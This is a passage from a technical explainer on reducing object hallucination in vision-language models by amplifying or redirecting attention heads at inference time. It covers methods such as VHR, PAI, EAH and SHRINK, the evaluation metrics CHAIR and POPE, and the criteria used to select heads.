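# Amplifying attention heads at inference time to make vision-language models rely on the image

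## Why do vision-language models describe things that are not in the image?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image, encoded as vectors, together with text, and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene. Their answers are fluent, but they sometimes mention things that usually appear in that kind of scene and are missing from the image. For example, a model may mention a fridge when describing a photograph of a kitchen with no fridge in it. Researchers call the mention of an object that is not in the image object hallucination.

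Most remedies either retrain the model or change how it picks each word. Head amplification instead multiplies the outputs of selected attention heads while the model runs, leaving the trained weights unchanged. These heads are the units inside the network that carry information from the image to the text. The method assumes that the visual information often reaches the model, but the text follows the statistics of the training data anyway. The evidence for this is decent but incomplete, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how an image influences the text.

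### From pixels to words

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as a vision encoder, a language model, and a connecting network that aligns the two. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, align them on pairs of images and captions, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images. In LLaVA, an open model common in this literature, the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the language model is Vicuna, a text-only chat model.

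The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. The connecting network maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the resulting vectors, called image tokens, much as it processes the words of the prompt. LLaVA passes on all the encoder's vectors, while InstructBLIP, another common test model, first condenses them into fewer.

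Text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At step $t$ the model takes the image tokens $x_V$, the user's text $x_T$ and everything it has generated so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest scheme, greedy decoding, it takes the most probable one:

$$y_t = \arg\max \; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_V, x_T).$$

The model then adds the new token to its input and predicts the next one. An invented word also makes later sentences less reliable, because every later word depends on it.

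### What an attention head does

The model has a stack of layers between its input and output. Each position in the sequence has a vector called the residual stream, which is a running sum of the layers' results. Each layer adds to this sum through an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The image can therefore affect the next word only through attention.

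The attention module consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including the current one, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head output is the sum of the value vectors under these weights:

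$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Suppose attention covers only three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first position is an image token from the patch that shows a toaster, that patch's value vector gets two thirds of the weight, and information about the toaster reaches the position where the model predicts its next word.

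The layer then concatenates the outputs of all its heads into one long vector, multiplies it by an output matrix $W^O$ and adds the product to the residual stream. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, point out that one can slice $W^O$ into blocks, one per head, and write the same result as a sum:

$$A_1W_1^O + A_2W_2^O + \dots + A_nW_n^O,$$

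where $A_i$ is the output of head $i$. Each head thus makes its own separable contribution, and anyone who wants to strengthen one head can multiply one term and leave the others alone. Their method, Vision-aware Head Reinforcement (VHR), does this for heads that respond to the image.

The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word. For a new token, it computes only that token's query, key and value, and reads the rest from the cache. It computes the keys and values of the image tokens once, before the first word of the answer, and they stay in the cache unchanged until the answer ends. The model therefore has the same visual information available when it generates the two-hundredth word as when it generates the first. If the image has less influence by then, the reason must be how the heads weight it and what else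 has accumulated in the residual stream.

### The language prior

The language prior is what the model would output based on its training and the text, without the image. It affected captioning systems well before the current generation of models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a system that captioned a picture as a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when the picture had no fork. To find the source of such errors, they trained two auxiliary models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and for this picture it predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its top prediction was "fork". Among the captioning systems in the study, those that hallucinated more also tended to make the errors that the word-only model would have made.

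Those were small networks trained on one dataset, but in 2023 Li and colleagues found a related pattern in models built on large language models. They used MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object, which had also supplied much of the models' instruction data. In four models, 42% to 55% of the invented objects in an image belonged to the ten most common types in the collection. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten types that most often appear with one. These figures partly reflect how readily the models name common objects, correctly or not, so on their own they are only suggestive.

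He and colleagues demonstrated this more directly. They asked a model to describe an image, and its description began accurately but drifted into objects that were not there. They then removed the image and had the model continue from the original prompt and the accurate first part of the description. Even without the image, the continuation closely resembled the invented passage, which described cups, bowls and chairs around a table with a vase of roses.

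Beyond this single case, He and colleagues measured how much the outputs of the most responsive heads changed when they removed the image, using 500 images. The change was generally smaller at words for invented objects than at words for objects that were in the image. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts generated tokens by how their probability depends on the image. It traces the invented objects among the image-independent tokens mainly to language generation rather than to poor extraction of visual information.

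A word that a model would predict even without the image is more suspect, but it isn't necessarily wrong. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues compare a model's predictions with and without the image along a sentence about a man, likely a chef, standing in a kitchen. The word "kitchen" is very probable in both cases because "chef" already suggests it, and it is also correct. Prepositions are similarly predictable without the image, as is "butter" after "peanut". Training instils these language priors because they are usually right, but they can mislead the model when a scene is unusual.

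### Reliance on the image over the length of an answer

Favero and colleagues turned the comparison into a measurement. At each step they ran the model on the same text $y_{<t}$ and prompt $x$, once with the image $c$ and once without, and took the distance between the two next-word distributions:

$$\text{dist}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, c),\; p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big).$$

They mostly used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. For LLaVA's captions of MSCOCO images, the average distance shrank as the caption grew. Very few invented objects appeared near the start of the captions, but their number rose toward the end. In one example, the caption so far is "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven, a", and the model gives a high probability to "fridge", as the prior would suggest, although the photograph shows a toaster.

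Later work finds the same basic trend. *NoLan* (2026) repeats the comparison using Kullback–Leibler divergence instead and finds that predictions with and without the image become more alike later in the response, though some samples deviate. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) examines attention weights. Across four benchmarks and every model in the study, attention to the image tokens peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines steadily, while attention to the model's own earlier text keeps rising.

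The fall in attention to the image may not be entirely a defect. Some of it occurs because softmax weights sum to 1 and each new word adds a position that competes for them. *AdaIAT* (2026) argues that the text already written holds a condensed version of the image, organised around the user's question, and that words for real objects attend to that text more strongly than words for invented ones. If so, a late word can depend on the image indirectly, through the earlier text. Removing the image does not settle whether this is happening, because the earlier text remains, along with everything the model took from the image while writing it. Favero and colleagues grant that the fading is harmless if the caption has already extracted all the relevant information.

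The tendency of invented objects to appear late in captions is harder to dismiss, but it is a correlation. If captions mention large, obvious objects first, the model has fewer true things to add later, so position alone could explain part of the effect. The most defensible reading is that as an answer gets longer, its words depend more on earlier words, and the model relies on its language prior to fill in what those words leave out. This is a narrower claim than "the model forgets the image."

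### Counting invented objects: CHAIR and POPE

Most evidence on head amplification comes from two measurements, both with quirks that affect how much to trust a reported improvement.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which checks the objects in a caption against the objects known to be in the image. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

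If ten captions mention 40 objects in total, and four of those objects, spread across three captions, are not in the images, then CHAIR-S is 3/10, or 30%, and CHAIR-I is 4/40, or 10%. Lower scores are better. The scoring program maps synonyms to the 80 MSCOCO types ("player" counts as "person") but does not count a "hot dog" as a dog. It ignores objects outside the 80 types, whether or not they are in the image.

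CHAIR scores depend on how much the model writes. If the model in the example stopped each caption early and mentioned only 20 objects in total, one of them invented, CHAIR-S would drop to 10% and CHAIR-I to 5%, but the model would not be using the image any better. Favero and colleagues note this loophole and also report Cover, the share of labelled objects that the captions correctly mention. If the ten images held 60 labelled objects, the long captions would have a Cover of 36/60, or 60%, and the short ones 19/60, about 32%. The wording of the prompt also affects CHAIR. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of image, CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the captions grew by about 40%. CHAIR scores therefore mean little unless they are reported with the prompt and caption length.

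Partly in response to these problems, Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The common version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three schemes:

- random: any type that is not in the image;
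- popular: the most frequent types in the dataset that are not in the image;
- adversarial: the types that most often occur together with what the image does show.

The last two test for the language prior directly. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything gets an F1 of about 67%, and in 2023 one of the tested models, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to almost all of the random questions. Because each answer is a single word, POPE is also of little use for studying what happens late in a long description.

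POPE's labels also contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label the images for *RePOPE* and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With the corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 fell to tenth. Many models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, so a half-point gain on POPE deserves little weight.

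A model can score high on POPE and still make perceptual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths and miscounted objects, neither of which CHAIR or POPE would detect. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual judgement, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception.

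## What does multiplying a head's output do inside the model?

Each head adds its own term to a layer's output, so amplifying a head puts one extra factor into a sum. If $g_i$ is the gain of head $i$, the attention module adds

$$g_1A_1W_1^O + g_2A_2W_2^O + \dots + g_nA_nW_n^O$$

to the residual stream instead of the sum without gains. A gain of 1 leaves a head as it was, 0 removes its contribution, and a negative gain reverses it. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, apply the gains after the heads have computed their outputs but before the output matrix $W^O$ combines them. By then each head has already set its attention weights and added up its value vectors. The gain therefore can't change which parts of the image the head drew on in that layer. It changes only how much the result counts against everything else in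 the stream.

Let $y = A_hW_h^O$ be the term of one head, and let $x$ be the residual stream just after the attention module has added its output. With a gain of $g$ on that head, the stream becomes

$$\tilde{x} = x + (g-1)\,y.$$

A gain of 2 adds one more copy of what the head wrote, and a gain of 4 adds three more.

### Why direction matters

A real residual stream has thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the stream is (10, 3), of which one head wrote (0, 3). The cosine of the angle between the stream and the head's direction is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is $3/\sqrt{10^2+3^2}$, or about 0.29. Gains of 2 and 4 turn the stream towards the head:

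| Gain | Residual stream | Rescaled to length 1 | Cosine with the head's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 3) | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.29 |
| 2 | (10, 6) | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.51 |
| 4 | (10, 12) | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.77 |

The rescaled vectors matter because the next module receives a normalised copy of the stream. Normalisation divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives it a fixed length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Multiplying the whole stream by ten would leave the next module's input unchanged, because that input depends only on the proportions between the coordinates.

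A gain therefore works by changing the direction of the stream, which reduces the share of other directions in it. In the table, the gain leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but that coordinate's share still falls from 0.96 to 0.64 as the gain rises to 4. If that coordinate carried the grammar of the sentence, later layers would receive a weaker grammar signal.

The same gain also has a larger effect when the head's output is already large. If the head had contributed only (0, 0.3) to the stream, a gain of 2 would raise the cosine from 0.29 to 0.31.

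The extra copy of $y$ stays in the residual stream, so it also affects later layers. If the next layer added (5, 0), the cosine would be 0.20 without the gain and 0.37 with a gain of 2. In practice, the gain would also change what the next layer adds, because that layer's input now points in a different direction. Later heads form different queries and may attend to different positions. The keys and values that the model stores for the current position also change, and these influence every word that follows. Lu and colleagues argue that the adjustments compound across layers in this way. A gain in an early layer passes through more of this later computation than a gain near the output, and the formula alone is not enough to predict its effect on the next word.

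### Head scaling in text models

The idea of scaling selected heads came to vision-language models from text models. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact from training. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. The model could give the in-context answer, London, or the memorised one, Warsaw. They built 62,992 such prompts from 248 countries and their capitals.

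They then looked for heads that pushed the model towards one answer or the other. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model with 384 heads, they multiplied each head's term in the layer output by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The difference between the two cities' scores showed which answer the head promoted. They picked one memory head and one in-context head from those that consistently promoted one type of answer, and tuned a multiplier for each on 200 examples. They applied the multiplier to the head's value vectors, which is the same as multiplying its output because the output is a weighted sum of those vectors.

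The largest effect came from multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7, which raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the in-context head, which is the closest parallel to amplifying an image head, increased in-context answers by only 12%. Amplifying the memory head raised memorised answers from 43% to 50%. In this experiment, counteracting the competing source did far more than strengthening the desired one. That is a bad sign for methods that only amplify, although the experiment covered only one small model and one type of question.

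The heads also had narrower functions than their names suggest. When Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and multipliers to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, both kinds of answer became less common and the model gave more invalid answers. The memory head's weights promoted geographical words in particular, which helped it recall memorized answers because all the original questions were about capitals.

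He et al. cite this work as the inspiration for VHR. They replaced the contrast between memory and prompt with one between text and image. They also select heads separately for each image, which reduces the risk of relying on a head outside its domain.

### What the VHR paper proves

He and colleagues also justify the scaling mathematically. Take a single head and a gain above 1. Let $Z$ be the normalised input that the layer's feed-forward network receives without the gain, and $\tilde{Z}$ the input it receives with the gain. Let $Z_h$ be the input it would receive if the stream contained nothing but that head's term. Their proposition is that

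$$\cos(\tilde{Z}, Z_h) > \cos(Z, Z_h).$$

This is the pattern in the table above, stated for any number of coordinates. The proof expresses both cosines in terms of $x$ and $y$ and bounds their difference from below. One inequality in the proof is wrong. Its left side is supposed to be larger, but if $x$ and $(g-1)y$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the left side is about 0.71 and the right side is 1.

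The proposition itself is still true, and there is a shorter proof. Split $x$ into a part along the direction of $y$, with signed length $a$, and a part perpendicular to it, with length $b$. The cosine between $x$ and $y$ is then

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

Amplifying the head adds $(g-1)\lVert y\rVert$ to $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The fraction rises with $a$ unless $b = 0$, in which case the stream and the head's term already lie on one line.

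The paper treats the learned weights of the normalisation step as a single constant, but a real model has a separate weight for each coordinate. This doesn't change the direction of the effect. Fixed weights turn $x$ into some $x'$ and $y$ into some $y'$, and the amplified stream becomes $x' + (g-1)y'$, so the same proof applies. The weights do change the size of the effect. With weights of 1 and 0.1 in the earlier example, a gain of 2 raises the cosine only from 0.03 to 0.06.

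A more serious restriction is that the proposition covers one head at a time, while VHR scales half the heads in a layer together. Suppose the first head again writes (0, 3), a second head writes (8, −2), and everything else in the stream sums to (2, 2). The total is still (10, 3). Doubling both heads gives (18, 4), which turns the stream away from the first head's direction, lowering the cosine from 0.29 to 0.22. The proposition still guarantees that the stream turns towards the sum of the scaled terms, here (8, 1), but whether a particular useful head gains anything depends on what the other heads write.

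The proposition also holds whether or not the amplified content is correct. It applies equally to a head that correctly represents a toaster in a photograph, a head that represents it as a bread bin, the memory head in Pythia, and a head chosen at random. If a larger gain makes descriptions more accurate, that must be because of which heads were chosen, and only experiments can confirm the improvement.

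### VHR step by step

VHR does most of its work before the model generates the first word of its answer. It runs the model once with the image and instruction, and again with the same text but no image. It then goes through a chosen set of layers from the bottom up. In each layer, it scores every head by how much the head's output differs between the two runs, a measure that He and colleagues call vision-aware head divergence. It discards some misleading outliers, then multiplies the outputs of the higher-scoring half of the heads by 2 before moving to the next layer.

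This order matters because gains in one layer change the input of every layer above it. If VHR scored all the heads before scaling any, the scores for the upper layers would be based on inputs that the scaling then changed. Working upwards lets VHR score each layer with the gains below it already applied, and select and amplify heads in one pass through the model instead of two.

From the second word on, VHR stops scoring heads and keeps multiplying the same ones by the same gain. The key-value cache stores keys and values that reflect the gains in place when the model first processed each token. If VHR selected heads separately for every word, the query for a new word would be used with keys and values from a differently modified model. He and colleagues therefore fix the heads at the start and report that this is enough to reduce hallucination.

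This choice has a drawback because the heads that respond to the image at the first word of a description, often something like "The", must also work for a vase mentioned eighty words later. Plots in He et al. show that the scores vary from one generation step to another. Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption, so the method selects its heads when the model least needs correction.

VHR modifies the second layer and the last 14 layers in the LLaVA models, and the last 18 in InstructBLIP. LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA version with higher image resolution, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and VHR doubles the outputs of about 240 of these 1,024 heads. The Pythia intervention changed only one head. The gain of 2 is a compromise between correcting errors and disturbing the model. Lu and colleagues worked with multimodal reasoning models and also amplified text-oriented heads in deep layers. They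 got the best trade-off with a gain of only about 1.14.

The extra computing time is small because each answer needs only one additional pass, followed by multiplications. If the selected heads never changed, one could build the gain into the output matrix, since $(gA_h)W_h^O = A_h(gW_h^O)$. VHR cannot use this shortcut because it selects heads separately for each image.

### Four ways to strengthen a head

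Multiplying a head's whole output is the simplest way to increase its influence, but a head that responds to the image rarely takes all its information from the image. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) identified the 20 heads in LLaVA-NeXT that most favoured what an unusual image showed over what the model would expect. At the position where the model produces its answer, these heads put about 60% of their attention on image tokens and the rest on text. The average head put 22% on image tokens.

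Consider a head with exactly this split. Suppose the value vectors of the text tokens average (5, 0) under the head's attention weights, and those of the image tokens average (0, 10). The head output is then

$$0.4\,(5, 0) + 0.6\,(0, 10) = (2, 6).$$

Let a positive second coordinate favour the word "toaster" and a negative one favour "fridge". This image shows a toaster. A second image shows a fridge, its tokens average (0, −10), and the head output is (2, −6). Four operations on this head give different results:

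| Operation | Toaster image | Fridge image |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | (2, −6) |
| Double the whole output | (4, 12) | (4, −12) |
| Double the attention to the image, then renormalise | (1.25, 7.5) | (1.25, −7.5) |
| Double the deviation from the average output (2, 0) | (2, 12) | (2, −12) |
| Add the fixed vector (0, 3) | (2, 9) | (2, −3) |

Doubling a head's whole output doubles its text part along with its image part, so the mixture stays at 60 to 40. The image gains influence only because this head now counts for more relative to heads that attend mostly to text. If the text part carries the language prior, doubling the output strengthens that prior too.

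**Scaling only the attention to image tokens** changes the mixture. Doubling the image weight from 0.6 to 1.2 leaves the other weight at 0.4, and dividing both by their sum makes the image share 75%. Because the weights must still add up to 1, the image part of this head's output can grow by a factor of at most $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, while a gain on the whole output has no such limit.

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, were early users of this second approach for reducing hallucination. Their method, PAI, works on the scores before the softmax. For every image token $j$ it replaces the score $s_j$ by

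$$s_j + c\,|s_j|,$$

where $c$ sets the strength, for example 0.5 in LLaVA. The softmax then redistributes attention across all positions. PAI edits only the scores for the position that is predicting the next word, and it does not select heads at all. Liu and colleagues reasoned that heads with low attention to the image would receive a smaller push anyway. PAI also subtracts predictions made without the image, which is a form of contrastive decoding.

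Other methods edit the weights after the softmax. Ortu and colleagues multiply the image weights of one group of heads and the text weights of another, and their formula has no renormalising step. Doubling the image weights this way would give (2, 12) in the example, because the total weight rises from 1 to 1.6. *AdaIAT* does renormalise, but it raises attention to the text the model has already written instead of the image. It uses data to set a separate boost for each head, which is larger the more that head's attention to this text drops at invented objects compared with real ones.

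**Scaling the deviation from the average** leaves alone whatever the head writes on every input. If $\bar{A}$ is the average head output over many inputs, the new output is

$$\bar{A} + g\,(A - \bar{A}).$$

In the example, the text part is the same for both images, so this operation isolates the visual difference perfectly. In real heads, however, the average can include visual features common to most photographs, and the deviation includes changes in the text as well as in the image. The method also requires computing the average beforehand on a suitable set of inputs. Setting the gain to 0 in this formula gives mean ablation, which *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses to test what a group of heads contributes.

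**Adding a fixed vector** differs from the other three because the addition does not depend on the image. In the table, it strengthens "toaster" when the image shows a toaster and weakens "fridge" when the image shows a fridge. A fixed vector can perhaps move a model towards a general habit, such as caution about naming objects, but it cannot supply the information that a particular picture contains a fridge. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on text models, which shifted internal activations towards truthful answers, usually needed extra training to find a suitable direction. For PAI, they used the model's existing attention to the image as the direction.

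In this comparison, scaling attention is more selective than scaling the head's whole output, but its effect is more limited. The comparison uses a toy head in which all image tokens carry useful content, which is not true of real models.

### Attention sinks

Some positions, called attention sinks, draw a large share of attention while carrying little content. The best-known sink in language models is the marker at the start of the text. Liu and colleagues describe sinks as a pattern that emerges when a model has more attention than it uses for content, because each head's softmax weights must sum to 1 and the excess has to go somewhere.

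Image tokens can also be attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 gave high attention to the same few irrelevant image tokens whatever word it was processing, whether "knife" or "cup". The vectors at these positions had extreme values in the same few coordinates as the vector at the start marker. LLaVA-1.5-7B has two such coordinates. Kang and colleagues counted a token as a sink if its value in one of these coordinates was at least 20 times the root mean square of its whole vector. Removing the visual sinks barely changed the model's performance, even though they had received so much attention.

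Suppose the head in the earlier example, which has 60% of its attention on the image, puts 50 of those 60 points on a sink and only 10 on patches that show something relevant. Doubling the image attention and renormalising raises the image total to 75%, with 62.5 points on the sink and 12.5 on the relevant patches. Measuring only the total attention to the image would show a large improvement, although the relevant patches gained just 2.5 points.

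PAI's formula can make attention across image tokens more uneven. With a strength of 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 6 and a score of 1 becomes 1.5. The first token previously received about 20 times as much attention as the second, and now it receives about 90 times as much. Where scores are positive, the tokens with the highest scores gain most, and a sink may well be among them. *PAINT* (2025) makes the broader criticism that PAI boosts every image token regardless of its significance, which can amplify noise. Liu and colleagues time the intervention by the layer at which the start marker becomes a sink, but the start marker is not an image token, so this does not address sinks within the image.

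In heads that focus on the image, Kang and colleagues' remedy takes attention from sink tokens and redistributes it to other image tokens. They report improvements across general, hallucination and vision-centred tasks. Scaling a head's whole output avoids part of the problem in another way. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, the sink adds almost nothing to the output before or after scaling. The contributions from the other tokens, including text tokens, all grow in proportion.

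### Are visual sinks harmful?

Another early attention method appears to contradict this. In *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) found fewer hallucinations when more heads in the first layers had dense "vision sinks". Their method, EAH, finds the head with the most such sinks in an early layer and copies its attention map to every other head in that layer. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR-S from 47.0% to 36.4% and CHAIR-I from 13.8% to 9.9%. The captions became slightly longer, but their recall of real objects fell from 76.6% to 74.9%. The POPE score did not change.

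The contradiction arises partly because Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues define "sink" differently. Zhang and colleagues count an image token as a sink if its average attention exceeds a threshold of about 0.0015 to 0.002. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, and a head that divided its attention equally among them would give each about 0.0017. A head with many sinks by this definition therefore spreads its attention widely over the image, and Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit as a global view of the picture. Kang and colleagues' sinks are a handful of tokens with extreme activations, which is nearly the opposite pattern.

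It is uncertain how far EAH's benefit extends to other models. When He and colleagues ran it, CHAIR-S fell from 49.7% to 38.8% on LLaVA-1.5, close to the original result, but rose from 45.3% to 46.4% on InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP has fewer image tokens, so a broad attention map may help less there.

More recently, Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave models the same image with different questions and compared attention layer by layer. In early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same regions for every question. In the middle layers, it shifted with the question, for example to the menu board for the price of an espresso and to the wall clock for the time. Averaging over all layers would hide this difference.

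One method, also called SAGE, uses a separate vision network to mark a region of interest in the image. In every head of a chosen layer, it adds 5 to the attention scores of image tokens inside the region and subtracts 2 from those outside. This multiplies the ratio of any inside token's attention weight to any outside token's by $e^7$, or about 1,100, so the intervention in that layer is very strong.

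Song and Yoo's main results use the best layer for each benchmark, which they present as an upper bound. Their fixed-layer test is more informative because they chose one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B in advance, using attention statistics and no benchmark answers. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, and from 57.1% to 62.3% on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. Changes on POPE and several other tests were small, which fits the idea that the method helps when the answer depends on one small area of the image.

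When the marked tokens were chosen at random, with their number, the layer and the strength unchanged, accuracy was 43.1% on TextVQA and 57.0% on GQA, both slightly below the unmodified model. The benefit therefore came from directing attention to the right patches. The choice of layer was just as important. On TextVQA, accuracy averaged 2.35% when the intervention was applied to sets of three very early layers, compared with about 62% for sets of three middle or three final layers.

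SAGE needs an outside network to locate the relevant patches, and a poorly chosen region will hide the real evidence. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, found a way to redistribute attention using only the model's own sink. This sink is the most-attended token before the image, usually the first token of the input. To find out why it attracts attention, they copied its key to another token. Attention to that token rose sharply, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B from about 0.02% to between 3% and 5%. Copying the sink's value vector had almost no effect, so the attraction comes from the direction of the key.

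Ordinary image and question tokens have keys that point partly along this direction or partly against it. Zhu and colleagues write the direction as a vector $u$ of length 1, and their method, SHRINK, removes a fraction $\beta$ of that component from every key $k_j$:

$$k_j' = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u.$$

Removing the sink component from tokens' scores changes how attention is divided among ordinary tokens. For example, token A has a score of 3, of which 2 comes from the sink direction, and token B has a score of 2, with no sink component. A receives $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as much attention as B. Removing half the sink component lowers A's score to 2, so both tokens receive equal attention. Removing all of it lowers A's score to 1, so B receives more. Lowering only the sink's own score would increase attention to both tokens, but A would still receive about 2.7 times as much as B.

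SHRINK applies this edit in heads that put at least 20% of their attention on the image or at least 20% on the question. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 percentage points on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.5 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 on Gemma-3-4B. The scoring counted unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong, so some of the gain may reflect better-formed answers rather than better perception. The direction still clearly matters, because in a separate run on the first two models, the sink direction gave gains of 4.6 and 3.6 points, while random directions never gave more than 0.4.

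Zhu and colleagues also measured the change in attention, which rose more for image tokens than for the question in all four models. Larger increases in attention to the image did not consistently come with larger improvements in accuracy. Attention to the image rose more in Gemma than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but Gemma's accuracy improved by less than a third as much.

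## How are the heads chosen?

Amplifying a head strengthens whatever it outputs, so the results depend on the rule that picks the heads. A typical model has around a thousand heads, with no labels for what each one does. Researchers have looked for the useful ones by removing the image, measuring attention, checking which word a head favours, copying activations between runs, and testing whether a head follows a region of the picture. These rules often pick different heads, because each measures something slightly different from visual grounding.

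### Removing the image

VHR scores heads by their vision-aware head divergence (VHD). For head $i$ in layer $l$ at generation step $t$, this is the Euclidean distance between the head's outputs with and without the image:

$$\text{VHD}_{l,i} = \big\lVert A_{l,i}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_V, x_T) - A_{l,i}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_T) \big\rVert.$$

When He and colleagues plotted these scores for LLaVA-1.5 at the first word of a description, a few heads stood out and most barely changed.

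A high score can be misleading because some heads become far more active when the image is removed. For example, a head whose output is (1, 0) with the image and (6, 0) without it has a score of 5, although it contributes little when the image is present. He et al. therefore set a head's score to zero if both the score and the squared length of the head's output without the image are more than one standard deviation above their averages for the layer.

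This outlier rule does not take into account how large a head's output is with the image. A head that outputs (0, 6) with the image and (6, 0) without it has a score of about 8.5, so the rule may discard it too, even though the two outputs are equally large and point in different directions. The rule lowered CHAIR-S from 36.9% to 33.3% on LLaVA-1.5 but made no difference on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-S was 25.0% with the rule and 24.6% without it.

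VHR then selects every head that scores above its layer's median. In a layer of 32 heads, this is normally 16, regardless of how many respond to the image. Only a few heads stood out in the plot, so many of the heads that VHR doubles probably carry little visual information.

The distance also favours heads with large outputs. A head whose output goes from (8, 0) without the image to (10, 0) with it scores 2, while one that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) scores only 1, even though it outputs nothing without an image. A more serious problem is that the comparison detects whether an image is present, not what it shows. Removing the image takes 576 tokens out of a LLaVA-1.5 prompt, and the softmax spreads their attention over the remaining text, which could be enough to change a head's output a lot. Comparing two different images of the same size would avoid this.

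He and colleagues also combine the scores into a token-level VHD, which measures how much the image affects the prediction of one word:

$$\text{T-VHD} = \sum_l \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \text{VHD}_{l,i}.$$

It adds up only the $k$ highest scores in each layer, so that the many unresponsive heads don't dilute the total. This is the measure that was generally lower at words for invented objects. It is a diagnostic for words, and VHR does not use it to select heads.

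To test whether each image needs its own heads, He and colleagues took the heads that VHR selected for one sample and amplified them for all images. The table gives CHAIR-S in percent:

| Model | No amplification | One sample's heads for all images | Heads selected per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 45.32 | 45.40 | 37.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.68 | 44.72 | 33.32 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.08 | 36.96 | 24.96 |

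On LLaVA-NeXT, amplifying the borrowed heads made hallucination worse than it was with no amplification. But this is a weak test of fixed selection in general, because the fixed set came from a single image. Averaging the scores over hundreds of images might find heads that help with most of them.

### Attention to the image

Lu and colleagues avoid the second run by using attention weights that the model computes anyway. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ from position $i$, the head's image share is

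$$S_v(h) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{image}} a_{ij}.$$

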